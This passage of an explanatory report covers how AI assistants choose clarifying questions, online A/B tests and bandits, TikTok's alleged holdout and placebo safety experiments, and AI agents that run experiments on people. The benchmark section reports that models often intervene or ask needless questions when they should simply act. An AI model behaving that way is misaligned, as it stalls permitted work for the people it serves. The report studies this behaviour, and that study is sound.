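Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two rewards directly. Their agent, REVOIR, uses a language model to write five guesses about what the user means and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. It drafts five questions, predicts the user's reply to each one under every guess, and estimates how good its final answer would then be. It asks the best question only if the expected improvement exceeds a penalty, which rises when messages exceed a word limit. They also built a version that worked the same way but used information gain as its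 reward.

Both versions answered ambiguous factual questions for a simulated user who had one meaning in mind. Under the tightest word limits, each averaged about two clarifying questions per conversation. Under the loosest, REVOIR averaged 5.6 and the information-gain version 9.1. REVOIR's answers also scored slightly higher, at 0.553 out of 1 against 0.536. The tight limits seem to have restrained both versions, but under the loose limits, only REVOIR had something else limiting its questions.

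The evidence that REVOIR asks fewer questions is stronger than the evidence for a difference in quality. In a second set-up, the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. The information-gain version reached 0.58 at its best, just above REVOIR's 0.57, but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections, compared with REVOIR's 3.6. REVOIR did well here because it could also count a draft answer as a way of learning. When mistakes are easy to correct, offering an answer and seeing whether the user objects can be better than asking first. All the users were language models, so the experiment provides little evidence of how patient real people would be.

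### Comparisons, decisions and open questions

One common way to elicit preferences is to show someone two options and ask which they prefer. Each choice narrows down a reward function, which is a formula that scores any option by how much the person would like it. The usual model is the one that Sadigh and colleagues used for drivers, in which worse-scoring choices are exponentially less likely. For two options, it becomes:

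P(picks A over B | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_w(A) − r_w(B))))

Here w stands for the person's hidden priorities, and r_w(A) is option A's score under those priorities. After each choice, the agent uses this probability in Bayes' rule to update its belief about w.

For example, suppose an assistant is trying to estimate how much a traveller would pay to save an hour. It starts by treating €10, €30 and €50 as equally likely. It offers a direct flight for €140 or a flight for €100 that takes two hours longer. At €10 an hour, the direct flight is €20 worse for the traveller. At €30 it is €20 better, and at €50 it is €60 better. If a €20 gap counts as one unit of score, the chances of choosing the direct flight are 27%, 73% and 95%. When the traveller picks the direct flight, the probabilities of €10, €30 and €50 become 14%, 37% and 49%.

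The next comparison should distinguish €30 from €50, for instance by making the direct flight €80 more expensive. If one flight were both cheaper and faster, nearly everyone would choose it, so the assistant would learn almost nothing from the answer. Two options that are almost equally good for everyone are also uninformative, because the choice between them is nearly random.

Comparisons spare people from putting numbers on their preferences, but a choice between two options yields at most one bit of information and can't reveal a wish that neither option reflects. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) discusses APPO, a system that shows people generated images and uses their choices to improve the prompt. APPO's developers acknowledge that it struggles to recover a key element missing from the original request, such as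 the main object in the picture.

Decision-theoretic elicitation chooses questions, including comparisons, by how much the answers would improve the decision. If those two flights are the only ones on sale, the assistant can stop asking once the traveller has picked the direct one, because finding out whether an hour is worth €30 or €50 to this traveller would not change the choice.

Li and colleagues trace this approach through work on utility elicitation in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Some of its methods don't use probabilities and instead limit the worst-case regret, the most the person could lose compared with the best choice for them. Suppose the assistant knows only that the traveller values an hour at between €10 and €50, and has not yet asked about the two flights. At worst, booking the direct flight would leave the traveller €20 worse off than booking the slower one, while booking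 the slower one would leave them €60 worse off. The assistant would therefore book the direct flight, and would ask first only if avoiding a possible €20 loss justified the interruption.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues applied decision-theoretic elicitation to cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Given examples of other users, their system, REVOIR, satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an agent that always asked. Because that agent had more answers to work with, some of REVOIR's advantage must have come from using the answers better.

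Open questions, such as "What is the picture for?", let people mention things the agent hadn't considered. M R and colleagues give the example of a request for an image of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of. Asking about the image's purpose would help the assistant choose between these questions, since the table probably matters more if the image is for a furniture catalogue.

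The value of an open question is harder to calculate because nobody can list all the possible replies. Dong and colleagues avoided the problem by allowing only yes/no and multiple-choice questions. REVOIR instead simulates a reply for each of its guesses. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) reports that models playing Twenty Questions did better when they compared questions by how well each would separate a list of candidate answers than when they judged the questions directly. The advantage was smaller for GPT-4o-mini than for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *GuessingGame* (2025), where a model asked free-form questions to identify a hidden object, a one-standard-deviation increase in information gain was associated with 43% shorter games. Information gain works well in these games because identifying the object is the whole task.

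All of these calculations depend on the model's probabilities. With Gemini 2.5 Flash playing both guessing games, Dong and colleagues compared their method with the best of several simpler rules, each tuned to the penalty for asking a question. With a penalty of 0.05 points per question, their method scored 5.01 and the best simpler rule scored 3.65. At 0.10, their method scored 1.38 and the best simpler rule 2.28. At 0.20, their method scored −0.96, below the 0 that an agent would score by never asking. An agent with accurate estimates should do at least as well on average as one that never asks, since it can choose not to ask. The negative score therefore suggests that the model overvalued its questions.

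### Questions that pay off later

It can be right to ask a question that has no value on its own. Suppose a traveller wants one of four equally likely departures: Saturday morning, Saturday evening, Sunday morning or Sunday evening. The right ticket is worth 10 points and a wrong one 0. A flexible ticket, valid for any of the four, is worth 6 because it costs more.

If the assistant asks nothing, its best choice is the flexible ticket, worth 6 points. Asking "Saturday or Sunday?" leaves two possible departures. A guess between them is worth 5 on average, so the flexible ticket is still the best choice. Also asking "Morning or evening?" identifies the right ticket, which is worth 10, so the two questions together add 4 points. If each question subtracts 1 point, the assistant should ask both. But an assistant that considers one question at a time would never ask the first, because it adds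 nothing by itself.

M R and colleagues note that earlier work on elicitation recognised this effect. Dong and colleagues' method and REVOIR both look only one question ahead, so they would miss it, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list as a limitation. Information gain does better here because each question yields a full bit, so it is a useful substitute when an agent can't plan far ahead and most of the uncertainty is relevant to the decision.

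Choosing each question for its information gain can also produce a poor sequence. The most informative next question may leave groups of candidates that the remaining questions don't separate well. To find the best sequence, an agent has to plan the whole conversation, which is usually impractical.

Dutta and colleagues made the problem small enough to solve exactly in a benchmark called Optimal Question Asking. A model has to identify a hidden item in a table by asking about one attribute at a time, and it always gets a true answer. If C is the set of items still possible and a yes/no question splits it into C_yes and C_no, the smallest expected number of further questions is

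Cost(C) = min over questions of [1 + (|C_yes| / |C|) × Cost(C_yes) + (|C_no| / |C|) × Cost(C_no)]

with a cost of zero when one item is left or no question can separate the rest. With four items, two even splits take 2 questions. Starting by separating one item from the other three takes 2.25 on average. A computer can work backwards from the smallest sets to find the best first question for the full table.

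The yes/no tables covered places, cars and animals, with 25 or 100 items each. Other tables had 100, 200 or 300 invented objects with eight attributes, such as colour and shape, and up to five values for each. In one transcript, the model started with 25 possible places, or 4.64 bits of uncertainty. It asked whether the place was coastal and got a "no", which left 9 places and 3.17 bits. Since 16 of the 25 places were coastal, the question's expected information gain was 0.94 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for a yes/no question.

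Dutta and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All seven narrowed down the candidates steadily, but they needed more questions than the optimal strategy. The models could not run code, and a short program could have kept track of the candidates and compared how each question would split them. The result shows a weakness in unaided planning, which may be smaller in newer models.

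### When models should ask and when they should proceed

The best choice may be to ask nothing. Li and colleagues tested this with puzzles about sharing out objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching pairs. The tasks came in pairs that looked alike, as in the apartment example, but called for different responses. In one, the model should act, because some action was right whatever the missing information turned out to be. In the other, it should ask about a preference, ask which rule the group wanted to apply, or, if nothing could satisfy the requirements, propose the permitted change with the lowest penalty. Exact solvers determined the right response to each of 4,320 tasks, half of which called for action.

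Getting both tasks in a pair right is a stricter test than overall accuracy, because a model that always asks would usually get one of the two right. Li and colleagues also reran half the tasks with a prompt that specified the form of the answer and asked for supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference.

| Model | Right decision | Both decisions in a pair right | Both right with evidence requested |
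|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% | 94.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.3% | 76.4% | 88.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.5% | 70.4% | – |

Most of the errors were unnecessary interventions, which in the terms used above are questions with zero value. GPT-6 Astra made 321 errors, 303 of them on tasks where it should have acted. Claude Sonnet 5 made 551, 468 of them on such tasks. Gemini's errors were less one-sided. It intervened on 11.3% of the tasks that called for action and failed to intervene on 5.5% of the others.

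The last column suggests one reason. To see that a question is unnecessary, a model has to work out the best action under each possible answer and notice that the same action is best in every case. Models did better when the prompt made them write this out, so they probably asked some of the needless questions because they had skipped this step. Specifying the form of the answer, without asking for evidence, also raised GPT-6 Astra's score on pairs from 85.7% to 89.2% on the tasks that Li and colleagues reran. How often a model asks therefore depends partly on how the prompt describes the response.

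Other tests have instead found that models ask too little. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4 mini decide whether to ask about an ambiguous question, it rarely asked for clarification, and it asked even less at higher reasoning settings. It seemed to spend the extra reasoning on composing an answer. *HiL Bench* sets programming and database tasks in which missing or contradictory information becomes apparent only during the work. Its score combines the share of a model's questions that were useful with the share of obstacles it asked about, so a model scores poorly if it asks constantly or guesses without asking. No leading model recovered more than a fraction of the performance it showed when it had all the information.

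These results are compatible. Li and colleagues listed asking as a possible response in their prompts and stated what information was missing. In *HiL Bench*, the model has to notice that information is missing while doing something else. A model may therefore ask too often when a prompt draws attention to the uncertainty, and not often enough when nothing does.

Earlier tests focused on whether models could find a good question. *QuestBench* (2025) gave models problems with exactly one missing fact, and they chose the right question only 40–50% of the time in logic and planning. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) had models play a version of Battleship in which they could either ask about the board or fire. The models struggled more than the 42 human players to ask informative questions.

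*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead scores the whole conversation. A model earns 1 point for identifying what a simulated user means, and loses points for the length of its messages and for unhelpful or redundant questions. Its regret is the difference between its score and that of a planner given the same possible meanings and penalties. Models that were about equally good at finding the right meaning still differed substantially in how efficiently they found it and when they stopped. The planner can only ask about distinctions that the benchmark's designers built in, so a model with zero regret could still have missed a better question.

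## Random experiments on users

An online service can learn about its users without asking them anything, by giving some of them a different version of a page or feature and comparing what the two groups do. This shows things that people couldn't report themselves, such as how much longer they would have stayed on an app if the buttons had been somewhere else.

### Why watching isn't enough

Suppose a video app offers a reminder to take a break, and half of its users switch it on. Without the reminder, heavy viewers watch 100 minutes a day and light viewers watch 40. The reminder cuts both figures by 10 minutes. But heavy viewers want it more, so they make up 80% of the people who switch it on and 20% of those who don't. People with the reminder average 78 minutes a day, and people without it average 52. A company that compared the two groups would conclude that the reminder adds 26 minutes,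 when it actually removes 10.

The comparison mixes up the effect of the reminder with the kind of people who choose it. The company could compare heavy viewers only with other heavy viewers, but it can't correct for differences it hasn't measured, such as who is worried about losing sleep. If a random draw decides who gets the reminder, both groups will contain about the same mix of people, including those worried about sleep. The averages become 60 minutes with the reminder and 70 without it, so the true effect is a reduction of 10 minutes.

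Companies also run these experiments because their staff are bad at guessing the results. The blog post *Design Testing* describes such tests on a website's design. Its author found it humbling to be "not very good at predicting whether a change will help", and thought colleagues were no better. The post calls the tests double blind, meaning that users don't know which version they have. In this report's terms, they are covert probes.

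### An A/B test step by step

Suppose a shop believes a new checkout page will raise the share of visitors who buy something from 10% to 11%. Before the experiment, it chooses that share as the outcome to compare. If it instead looked through 20 unrelated outcomes afterwards, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed the usual test for a real difference, even if the new page changed nothing.

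Next the shop works out how many people it needs. Two groups of n people will differ a little by luck, and the typical size of that difference, called the standard error, is √(2p(1−p)/n), where p is the share who buy. By convention, a difference counts as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens only 5% of the time when the two pages work equally well. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference δ must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

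n ≈ 16p(1−p)/δ²

With p at 0.10 and δ at 0.01, the shop needs about 14,400 people in each group, or "arm".

The software then assigns visitors at random. It commonly feeds each account number and the name of the test into a scrambling function that returns a number from 0 to 99. Users whose number is below 50 see the old page, and the rest see the new one. An account always gets the same number, so its user sees the same page on every visit.

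When both groups reach their planned size, the shop compares them. If 1,440 people bought something with the old page and 1,584 with the new one, the best estimate is that the new page raises the share of visitors who buy by 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 1.7. The shop should wait until the planned end before it decides. If it checked at five evenly spaced points and stopped at the first statistically significant difference, it would wrongly conclude that a page with no effect had one about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

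If the new page really is better by one percentage point, about 144 people shown the old page would have bought something had they seen the new one. Those missed purchases probably matter more to the shop than to them, but the same arithmetic would apply if the outcome were finding a job or getting help in a crisis. Nobody can identify the 144 afterwards, because the test measures only the difference between the averages.

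Detecting a smaller improvement takes more people, and a greater number miss out. For a rise of half a point, the shop would need 57,600 people in each arm, and 288 people in the worse arm would miss out. Each person in that arm loses half as much on average, but there are four times as many of them.

Rare harms are even harder to detect. If a new feature doubled the risk of a serious harm from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the formula gives a sample size of about 160,000 people per arm. With 14,400 per arm, which is enough to measure purchases, we would expect one or two cases in one arm and about three in the other. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the test could easily miss the harm.

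### A test on a programming tool

People are much more likely to notice a change in a tool they work with all day than a change to a shop's checkout page. In March 2026, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, found that an A/B test was shortening the plans the tool writes before it changes any code. A shorter plan is quicker to read, but it gives the programmer less chance to catch a mistake before the agent makes it.

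*Please do not A/B test my workflow* (ramoz, 2026), a complaint, drew a long discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News. The first person to reply thought that phrases such as "silent experimentation on users" and the comparison with Meta went too far. This commenter considered well-designed A/B tests acceptable, but not tests that greatly reduce a language model's effectiveness.

A second commenter argued that language models are a special case because they are already unreliable, and silent changes undo the considerable work that people who build on them do to keep the models' behaviour steady. The commenter added that a firm measuring whether Claude Code helps its programmers would have to throw away any negative result, because Anthropic might have put the firm in the worse arm of an experiment.

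A firm with hundreds of programmers spread across both arms of an experiment could still measure how much the tool helps on average as Anthropic delivers it. But it couldn't tell which version was responsible, and it might be measuring something Anthropic was about to withdraw. A firm with five programmers has a bigger problem, because most of them could be in the same arm by chance.

The same commenter raised the possibility of an undeclared test on a model that a company uses for hiring. The applicants would be bystanders, and two equally good candidates might get different results because of a random draw they didn't know about. Another participant replied that anyone who trusts a language model with hiring is to blame for what follows, but even if that is right, it doesn't help the applicants.

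Defenders of testing said that nearly every big technology company does it. One estimated that such a company runs about 10,000 experiments at once, many of them meant to make pages load faster or stop users from giving up. Another participant, who claimed to work in such organisations, answered that more than 90% of the experiments extract short-term value with unknown effects on usability. These estimates come from anonymous people describing different workplaces, so they are weak evidence of what a typical test is for.

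Others in the thread proposed testing changes on volunteers who know about the test and can comment on it. This would remove the secrecy and might reveal why people dislike a change. But volunteers differ from other users, so comparing the two groups would raise a problem similar to the one with the break reminder. The firm could avoid this by randomising among the volunteers, although the result would then apply only to the sort of people who volunteer. A volunteer group would also usually be too small to detect a one-point effect.

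### Holdout groups and the TikTok test

An A/B test normally ends when the company picks a version, but a holdout group stays on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one. Companies use holdouts because some effects take months to appear. People may click on a new feature at first because it is unfamiliar, or slowly get tired of an app that sends too many notifications. If the company moved everyone at once, it could only compare this year with last year, and many other things change in a year.

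In 2021 TikTok changed its recommendation algorithm to stop the app from flooding users with harmful material. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company kept a holdout group of 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, on the older feed for up to a year. TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", a measure of how much people keep using an app. This account comes from a confidential TikTok document that Bloomberg obtained and that a court has sealed.

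The holdout group included a 16-year-old boy from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok wrote the 14-page document in March 2023, after Bloomberg's magazine asked about the safety of teenagers. Its staff had reviewed the 7,563 videos that the boy saw in his last two weeks and found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles without breaking TikTok's rules, while almost 10% did break them. Staff concluded that the company's measures against such streams of similar videos "did not take effect on this user by design".

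In August 2026, US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to TikTok to ask why the control groups included minors and to call on the company to release the full review (Reddick, 2026, *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*). TikTok had told Bloomberg that it continued to invest in trust and safety, including systems that detect and remove content that breaks its rules.

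New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued TikTok in 2024 and added the experiments to an amended complaint in 2026. According to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026), the complaint alleges that TikTok gave the users in these tests an experience it had "made less safe by design". In a court filing, TikTok confirmed that some of its tests "may involve a portion of platform traffic that continued to receive the original experience". It denied that the tests make the platform less safe for those users and said it regularly tests new features, "like most companies".

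The two sides may be using different baselines. People in the holdout lost nothing compared with the day before the change, because their feed stayed the same, but they went without a protection that the other 90% had. The second comparison matters more for judging the experiment, since TikTok chose to keep those people on the old feed and could have reversed that choice at any time. The complaint is harsher, alleging that the company picked users at random and turned their safety features off, according to *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Jones, 2026).

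A holdout can serve users' interests if the company uses it to measure harm. A safety change might backfire, for example by hiding videos in which people describe how they recovered, and only a comparison group would show this reliably. But TikTok's reported aim was to measure stickiness. If it had already known how the change affected stickiness, it would apparently have had no reason to keep anyone on the old feed. The holdout was therefore a probe by the test set out at the start, and the information it was meant to provide was useful mainly to TikTok.

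A holdout of 15 million is also hard to explain unless a company wants to detect tiny changes or study small subgroups. For an average such as viewing time, the sample-size formula is the same except that the variance between people replaces p(1−p). If viewing times have a standard deviation equal to their average, and nine times as many people are on the new feed, a holdout of roughly 90,000 would be enough to detect a 1% change. Detecting a 0.1% change would take about 9 million.

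None of this shows that the newer feed would have saved the boy's life. The document establishes which feed he had and what it showed him, but a random experiment can't show what would have happened to one person in the other group. It could show whether people on the old feed saw more material about suicide on average, or came to harm more often. TikTok has the data on what each group saw, and publishing it would do a lot to settle whether the holdout was less safe.

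### A safety button that did nothing

The unsealed complaint also describes "ghost" experiments with Algo Refresh, a tool TikTok offered to people who wanted to reset their recommendations. Jones reports that in 2023 TikTok allegedly repeatedly gave thousands of users, including teenagers and children, a version that didn't work. They believed they had switched it on, but their feeds stayed the same. TikTok then allegedly compared them with users who had the working version, to see how long each group stayed and how advertising revenue changed. The company has broadly denied New York's allegations.

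A dummy version of the reset button helps separate the effect of the new feed from two other influences. People who press the button are probably unhappy with their feed, so comparing them with everyone else would give a biased result. Pressing the button might also change how someone uses the app, whatever the button does. TikTok could have dealt with the first problem without misleading anyone by offering the tool to a random half of its users and comparing everyone in that half with everyone in the other. This would have needed many more people, because most of them would never press the button.

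According to the complaint, a TikTok product manager objected at the time that the feature was about "algorithm transparency and control" and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". This objection applies less to the 10% holdout, whose members hadn't asked for anything, than to the people who pressed the reset button. If the allegation is true, TikTok led those people to believe the reset had worked. If they had known it hadn't, they could have closed the app or unfollowed certain accounts.

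### Algorithms that learn as they go

An A/B test keeps sending half the people to the worse version until the end, even when early results strongly favor the other. A bandit algorithm instead changes the share of people sent to each version as results come in. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, because the problem resembles a gambler's choice between machines with unknown odds.

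Thompson sampling is one of the simplest methods. For each version, the program keeps a probability distribution over the possible success rates. If all rates start out equally likely, then after s successes and f failures this is a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1. When a visitor arrives, the program draws one rate at random from each version's distribution and shows the version with the higher draw. It then records whether the visitor bought anything and updates the distribution for that version. The program therefore shows each version with a probability equal to the current estimated probability that it is the best one.

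Suppose 100 people have seen each checkout page, and 10 bought something with the old page and 15 with the new one. The curves still overlap a lot, so the new page wins the draw about 85% of the time. If 1,000 people had seen each page, and 100 had bought something with the old one and 150 with the new one, the old page would win fewer than 1 draw in 1,000. The program reduces the old page's share of visitors without anyone having to decide that the evidence is strong enough.

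That share never reaches zero, because the curves always overlap a little. An algorithm that stopped exploring could keep using the worse page. Suppose it showed each page to 10 visitors and from then on always used the page with the better record. With true sales rates of 10% and 11%, there is about a 20% chance that the better page would get no sales from its 10 visitors while the worse page got at least one, and the algorithm would then never show the better page again.

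Continued exploration loses few purchases, but the losses never stop. With purchase rates of 10% and 11%, each tenfold increase in the number of visitors eventually adds about 4,400 people who get the worse page, and about 44 lost purchases. An A/B test would stop after 14,400 people had seen the worse page. But it has a 20% chance of missing the improvement, and the shop might then leave everyone on the worse page.

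Changing the share of visitors sent to each page during an experiment makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a bandit moves most visitors to the new page in December, when people buy more anyway. The new page's average will then look better partly because more of its visitors came in December. Randomising was supposed to prevent this confusion, and analysts have to correct for it by comparing visitors who arrived at the same time.

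A bandit also protects people only from whatever the company counts as a failure. If TikTok had used one to maximise stickiness, and the older feed had turned out to be stickier, the algorithm would have moved more users onto it. One participant in the Claude Code discussion suggested letting clients report their profits, so that the provider's tests would favour whatever made clients more money. Another pointed out that a model which advised everyone to cut maintenance would score well in such a test and cause damage later. Waiting for long-term results reduces this danger but makes each test very slow.

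### When software decides what to try on whom

In the A/B tests above, a person wrote both versions and fixed the share of users who would get each one. A contextual bandit instead chooses a version for each visitor, using data such as age, location or past purchases, and it experiments on the visitors whose responses it predicts with the least confidence.

Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, examined systems like this under the name "autonomous experimentation". They acknowledged that large experiments on users were not new and that those on Facebook had already caused controversy. But they worried that systems that run experiments by themselves carry their own risks and were spreading to services that whole populations depend on, such as transport and healthcare. According to the project's page, Microsoft's *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* (2016),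 there was very little debate, even among scientists, about how such experiments are designed or how they affect people.

Bird and colleagues presented three principles for judging these systems: respecting users' autonomy, minimizing risk to them, and distributing the remaining risk fairly. The principles match those of the Belmont Report of 1979, a set of rules for research on people that followed the Tuskegee syphilis study scandal.

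The third is the easiest for bandits to break unintentionally. Suppose an algorithm has to try a poor option on about 5,000 people in a group to learn that it doesn't suit that group. That is 0.5% of a group of a million, but 25% of a group of 20,000. Because the algorithm needs the same number of trials in both groups, a member of the smaller one is 50 times as likely to get the poor option. An A/B test that assigned everyone's option with the same probabilities would spread the risk evenly, but it might miss that the smaller group reacts differently.

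Bird and colleagues also warned that some common ways of reducing harm are hard to apply to autonomous experiments. Advance review is probably one of them. A committee can review an A/B test beforehand because its plan specifies two versions, a number of people and an end date. A contextual bandit has only a rule for generating experiments, and which people get which option depends on data that don't exist yet. A committee could still review the rule, the list of options and who must be excluded from the experiments.

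The list of options was the most useful of these safeguards when the paper appeared, because people still wrote every option. A program that also writes the options removes that protection.

### AI agents that run the experiments

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that assists with A/B tests at Meta. Experiments often go wrong for practical reasons, such as a faulty configuration or an odd jump in the data, and finding the cause takes a lot of manual work. The agent retrieves results, checks them and diagnoses such problems. It doesn't choose what to test, ordinary software still does the statistics, and people decide whether to launch.

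*A/B Agent* (2026) describes a system that proposes changes to recommendation services' strategies and refines them over successive rounds. In a test without live users on three recommendation services, its proposals scored 21.2% higher than those of the best language model working alone. The researchers then tried its strategies on real users. Each round used 10% of the service's live traffic, with another 10% as a control.

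If every round of testing drew a fresh 10% of users at random, about 65% of users would receive at least one of the agent's proposed strategies within 10 rounds. A company can instead keep the same users in the test group, which exposes fewer people but exposes them to every bad strategy. Either way, comparing the test group with a control group shows whether a strategy improved the chosen outcome on average, but not whether it had effects that nobody measured.

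Agents have gone furthest in academic psychology, where they have carried out whole studies. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) reports a system that conceived an online experiment with 288 people, ran it, analysed the data and wrote the manuscript, all with very little human oversight. This took about 17 hours of computing, not counting data collection. The system completed three studies this way. The survey *AI4Research* (2025) describes an online trial with 1,193 participants in which AI managed recruitment, random assignment, treatments and data collection, and replicated eight classical hypotheses.

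More recent systems use the results of one experiment to choose the next. *AUTO-PSYCH* (2026), from Stanford, studied which sequences of coin flips seem more random to people. One part of the system proposes theories as computer models, fits them to the data and criticises them. Another part designs an experiment to test the models, runs it online and analyses the answers. In three separate series of experiments, the system arrived at theories that fitted the data better than those generated from the scientific literature.

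Like comparison questions, experiments are useful when rival theories predict different answers. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes a system that works with two competing theories in each cycle. It takes one experiment from each theory and recruits a separate group of participants for each experiment.

The participants in that study were adults signed up on Prolific, a website for paid research. Before starting, they saw a screen explaining the study's purpose, its risks, their right to withdraw and how their data would be handled, and they had to agree to continue. They received $0.80 for a session of about six to eight minutes, and the expected risks were no worse than mild fatigue or boredom. Users of a recommendation service usually get no such explanation, request for consent or payment, although an agent's experiments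 may affect what they see for weeks. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* argues more broadly that social media and generative AI constantly experiment on people without the institutional checks that apply to medical research.

The psychology studies show that agents can already run experiments on people, but mostly where a badly chosen experiment wastes only a few minutes of someone's time. They provide little evidence of how well an agent would judge risks to people who haven't agreed to take part.

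Trying ideas on old data first can reduce those risks. *GrowthHacker* (2025) points out that live tests take weeks and may harm users. It evaluates agents that improve the code for an alternative, off-policy evaluation, which uses records of what an earlier system did to estimate how a new one would have performed. For example, if the old system showed each visitor the new checkout page with a probability of 10%, each visitor who saw it counts as 10 visitors in the estimate of what would happen if everyone saw it.

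The method needs no new subjects, but it depends on the old system having chosen what to show at least partly at random. If the old system never showed the new page, the records contain nothing to reweight. Daley and colleagues mention another approach, in which language models act as simulated participants and try out a live website before the real test. Simulated users can reveal a broken button, but a company can only check whether they react as people do by comparing them with people.

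## When a probe changes the person

Most of the methods described so far, including Sadigh and colleagues' planner, assume that the hidden state stays the same while the agent measures it. An assistant that asks a traveller to compare flights also assumes that the traveller's priorities don't change during the comparison.

The assumption fails if a nudge turns a defensive driver into an aggressive one, as Sadigh and colleagues feared it might. In the lane example, a driver who slows down for a nudge has an 82% chance of being a yielding driver. Suppose the nudge irritates three in ten yielding drivers so much that they won't give way again. In 100 encounters, 55 drivers slow down. Of these, 45 were yielding drivers before the nudge but only about 32 still are, so the chance that a driver who slowed down will still yield is 57%. A car that ignores this will move over too confidently. If the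 driver then closes the gap, the car will conclude that it misjudged the driver from the start, even though its own nudge changed the driver.

Reactivity is a change in a person's behaviour or preferences caused by a probe. It can leave an agent worse off than if it hadn't probed, even when the probe is perfectly informative. Suppose a self-driving car wants to merge, and 95 drivers in 100 would let it in. A successful merge scores 1 point, a failed attempt loses 1 and waiting scores 0. If the car merges every time without probing, it earns 90 points. If it first nudges each driver, and the nudge reveals exactly who will give way but makes 10 of the 95 unwilling, it earns 85 points by merging in front of the 85 who are still willing and waiting for the other 15.

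### Asking about a behaviour can alter it

Asking people whether they will do something makes them more likely to do it. This question-behaviour effect is the most thoroughly measured kind of reactivity. In one study, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) pooled 116 tests with nearly 55,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of people who do something from 50% to roughly 60%.

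The real effect is probably smaller, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish. Correcting for this reduced the average to 0.15. The effect was also smaller outside laboratories (0.17, compared with 0.38 inside them) and when more time passed between the question and the behaviour.

Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, included only randomised trials on health and found an effect size of 0.06 across 43 comparisons. That would raise the share of people who do something from 50% to between 52% and 53%. In the six studies whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, the effect was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Registration makes it harder to choose a favourable outcome afterwards, so these studies deserve extra weight. But two-thirds of their participants came from one trial on bowel cancer screening,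 so the six studies don't rule out an effect on other behaviours.

The kind of question also seems to matter. Wood and colleagues found an effect of 0.29 when people predicted what they would do, but only 0.12 when they stated an intention, and the smaller effect could have been chance. The effect was largest for purchases and other consumer behaviour, at 0.34, and was not statistically significant for risky or undesirable behaviour. A shopping assistant's question such as "Do you think you'll replace your phone this year?" is therefore the sort most likely to change what the person does. A question about window seats is probably less likely to do so.

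It can be hard to predict whether asking about a behavior will make it more or less likely. Long, Huberts and colleagues (2025), in *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes*, found that health questionnaires made patients about 17% more likely to do things such as attend a check-up. But they also describe a study in which students drank more if researchers asked about their drinking habits just before they went into a bar, and less if researchers asked at home.

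Nearly all this evidence comes from questionnaires and interviews, so it is uncertain how well the figures apply to AI assistants. But even with an effect of 0.06, if a service asked a million people about something half of them would have done anyway, about 25,000 more would do it.

### Preferences made on the spot

A question can also help create the preference it is supposed to reveal. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies decades of research on such constructed preferences to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. One sign that a preference was constructed is that people choose A over B when they compare the two directly, but give B the higher score when they rate each separately. An assistant that asks a traveller to choose between pairs of flights could therefore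 reach a different conclusion from one that asks for ratings, even if the traveller answers honestly both times.

Some answers don't reflect even a temporary preference. People may reply just to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and give an unrelated answer a few months later. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority judgment of harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Some of that change could be due to which raters remained, but it shows how much the result depends on whose answers count as preferences.

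*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people would notice if someone swapped their choice. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI answers and then justified their choices. Four times per person, the justification page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to report 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One person praised a swapped answer as "specific and accurate" despite its factual errors.

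The texts were unfamiliar and participants had little at stake, so people might be more alert when choosing their own flight. Some participants may also have noticed without objecting, since 40% showed some sign of awareness. But *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes the same effect in a taste test, where experimenters secretly switched people's favourite jam and participants then justified the wrong one. The paper suggests that people work out what they like partly from what they have chosen.

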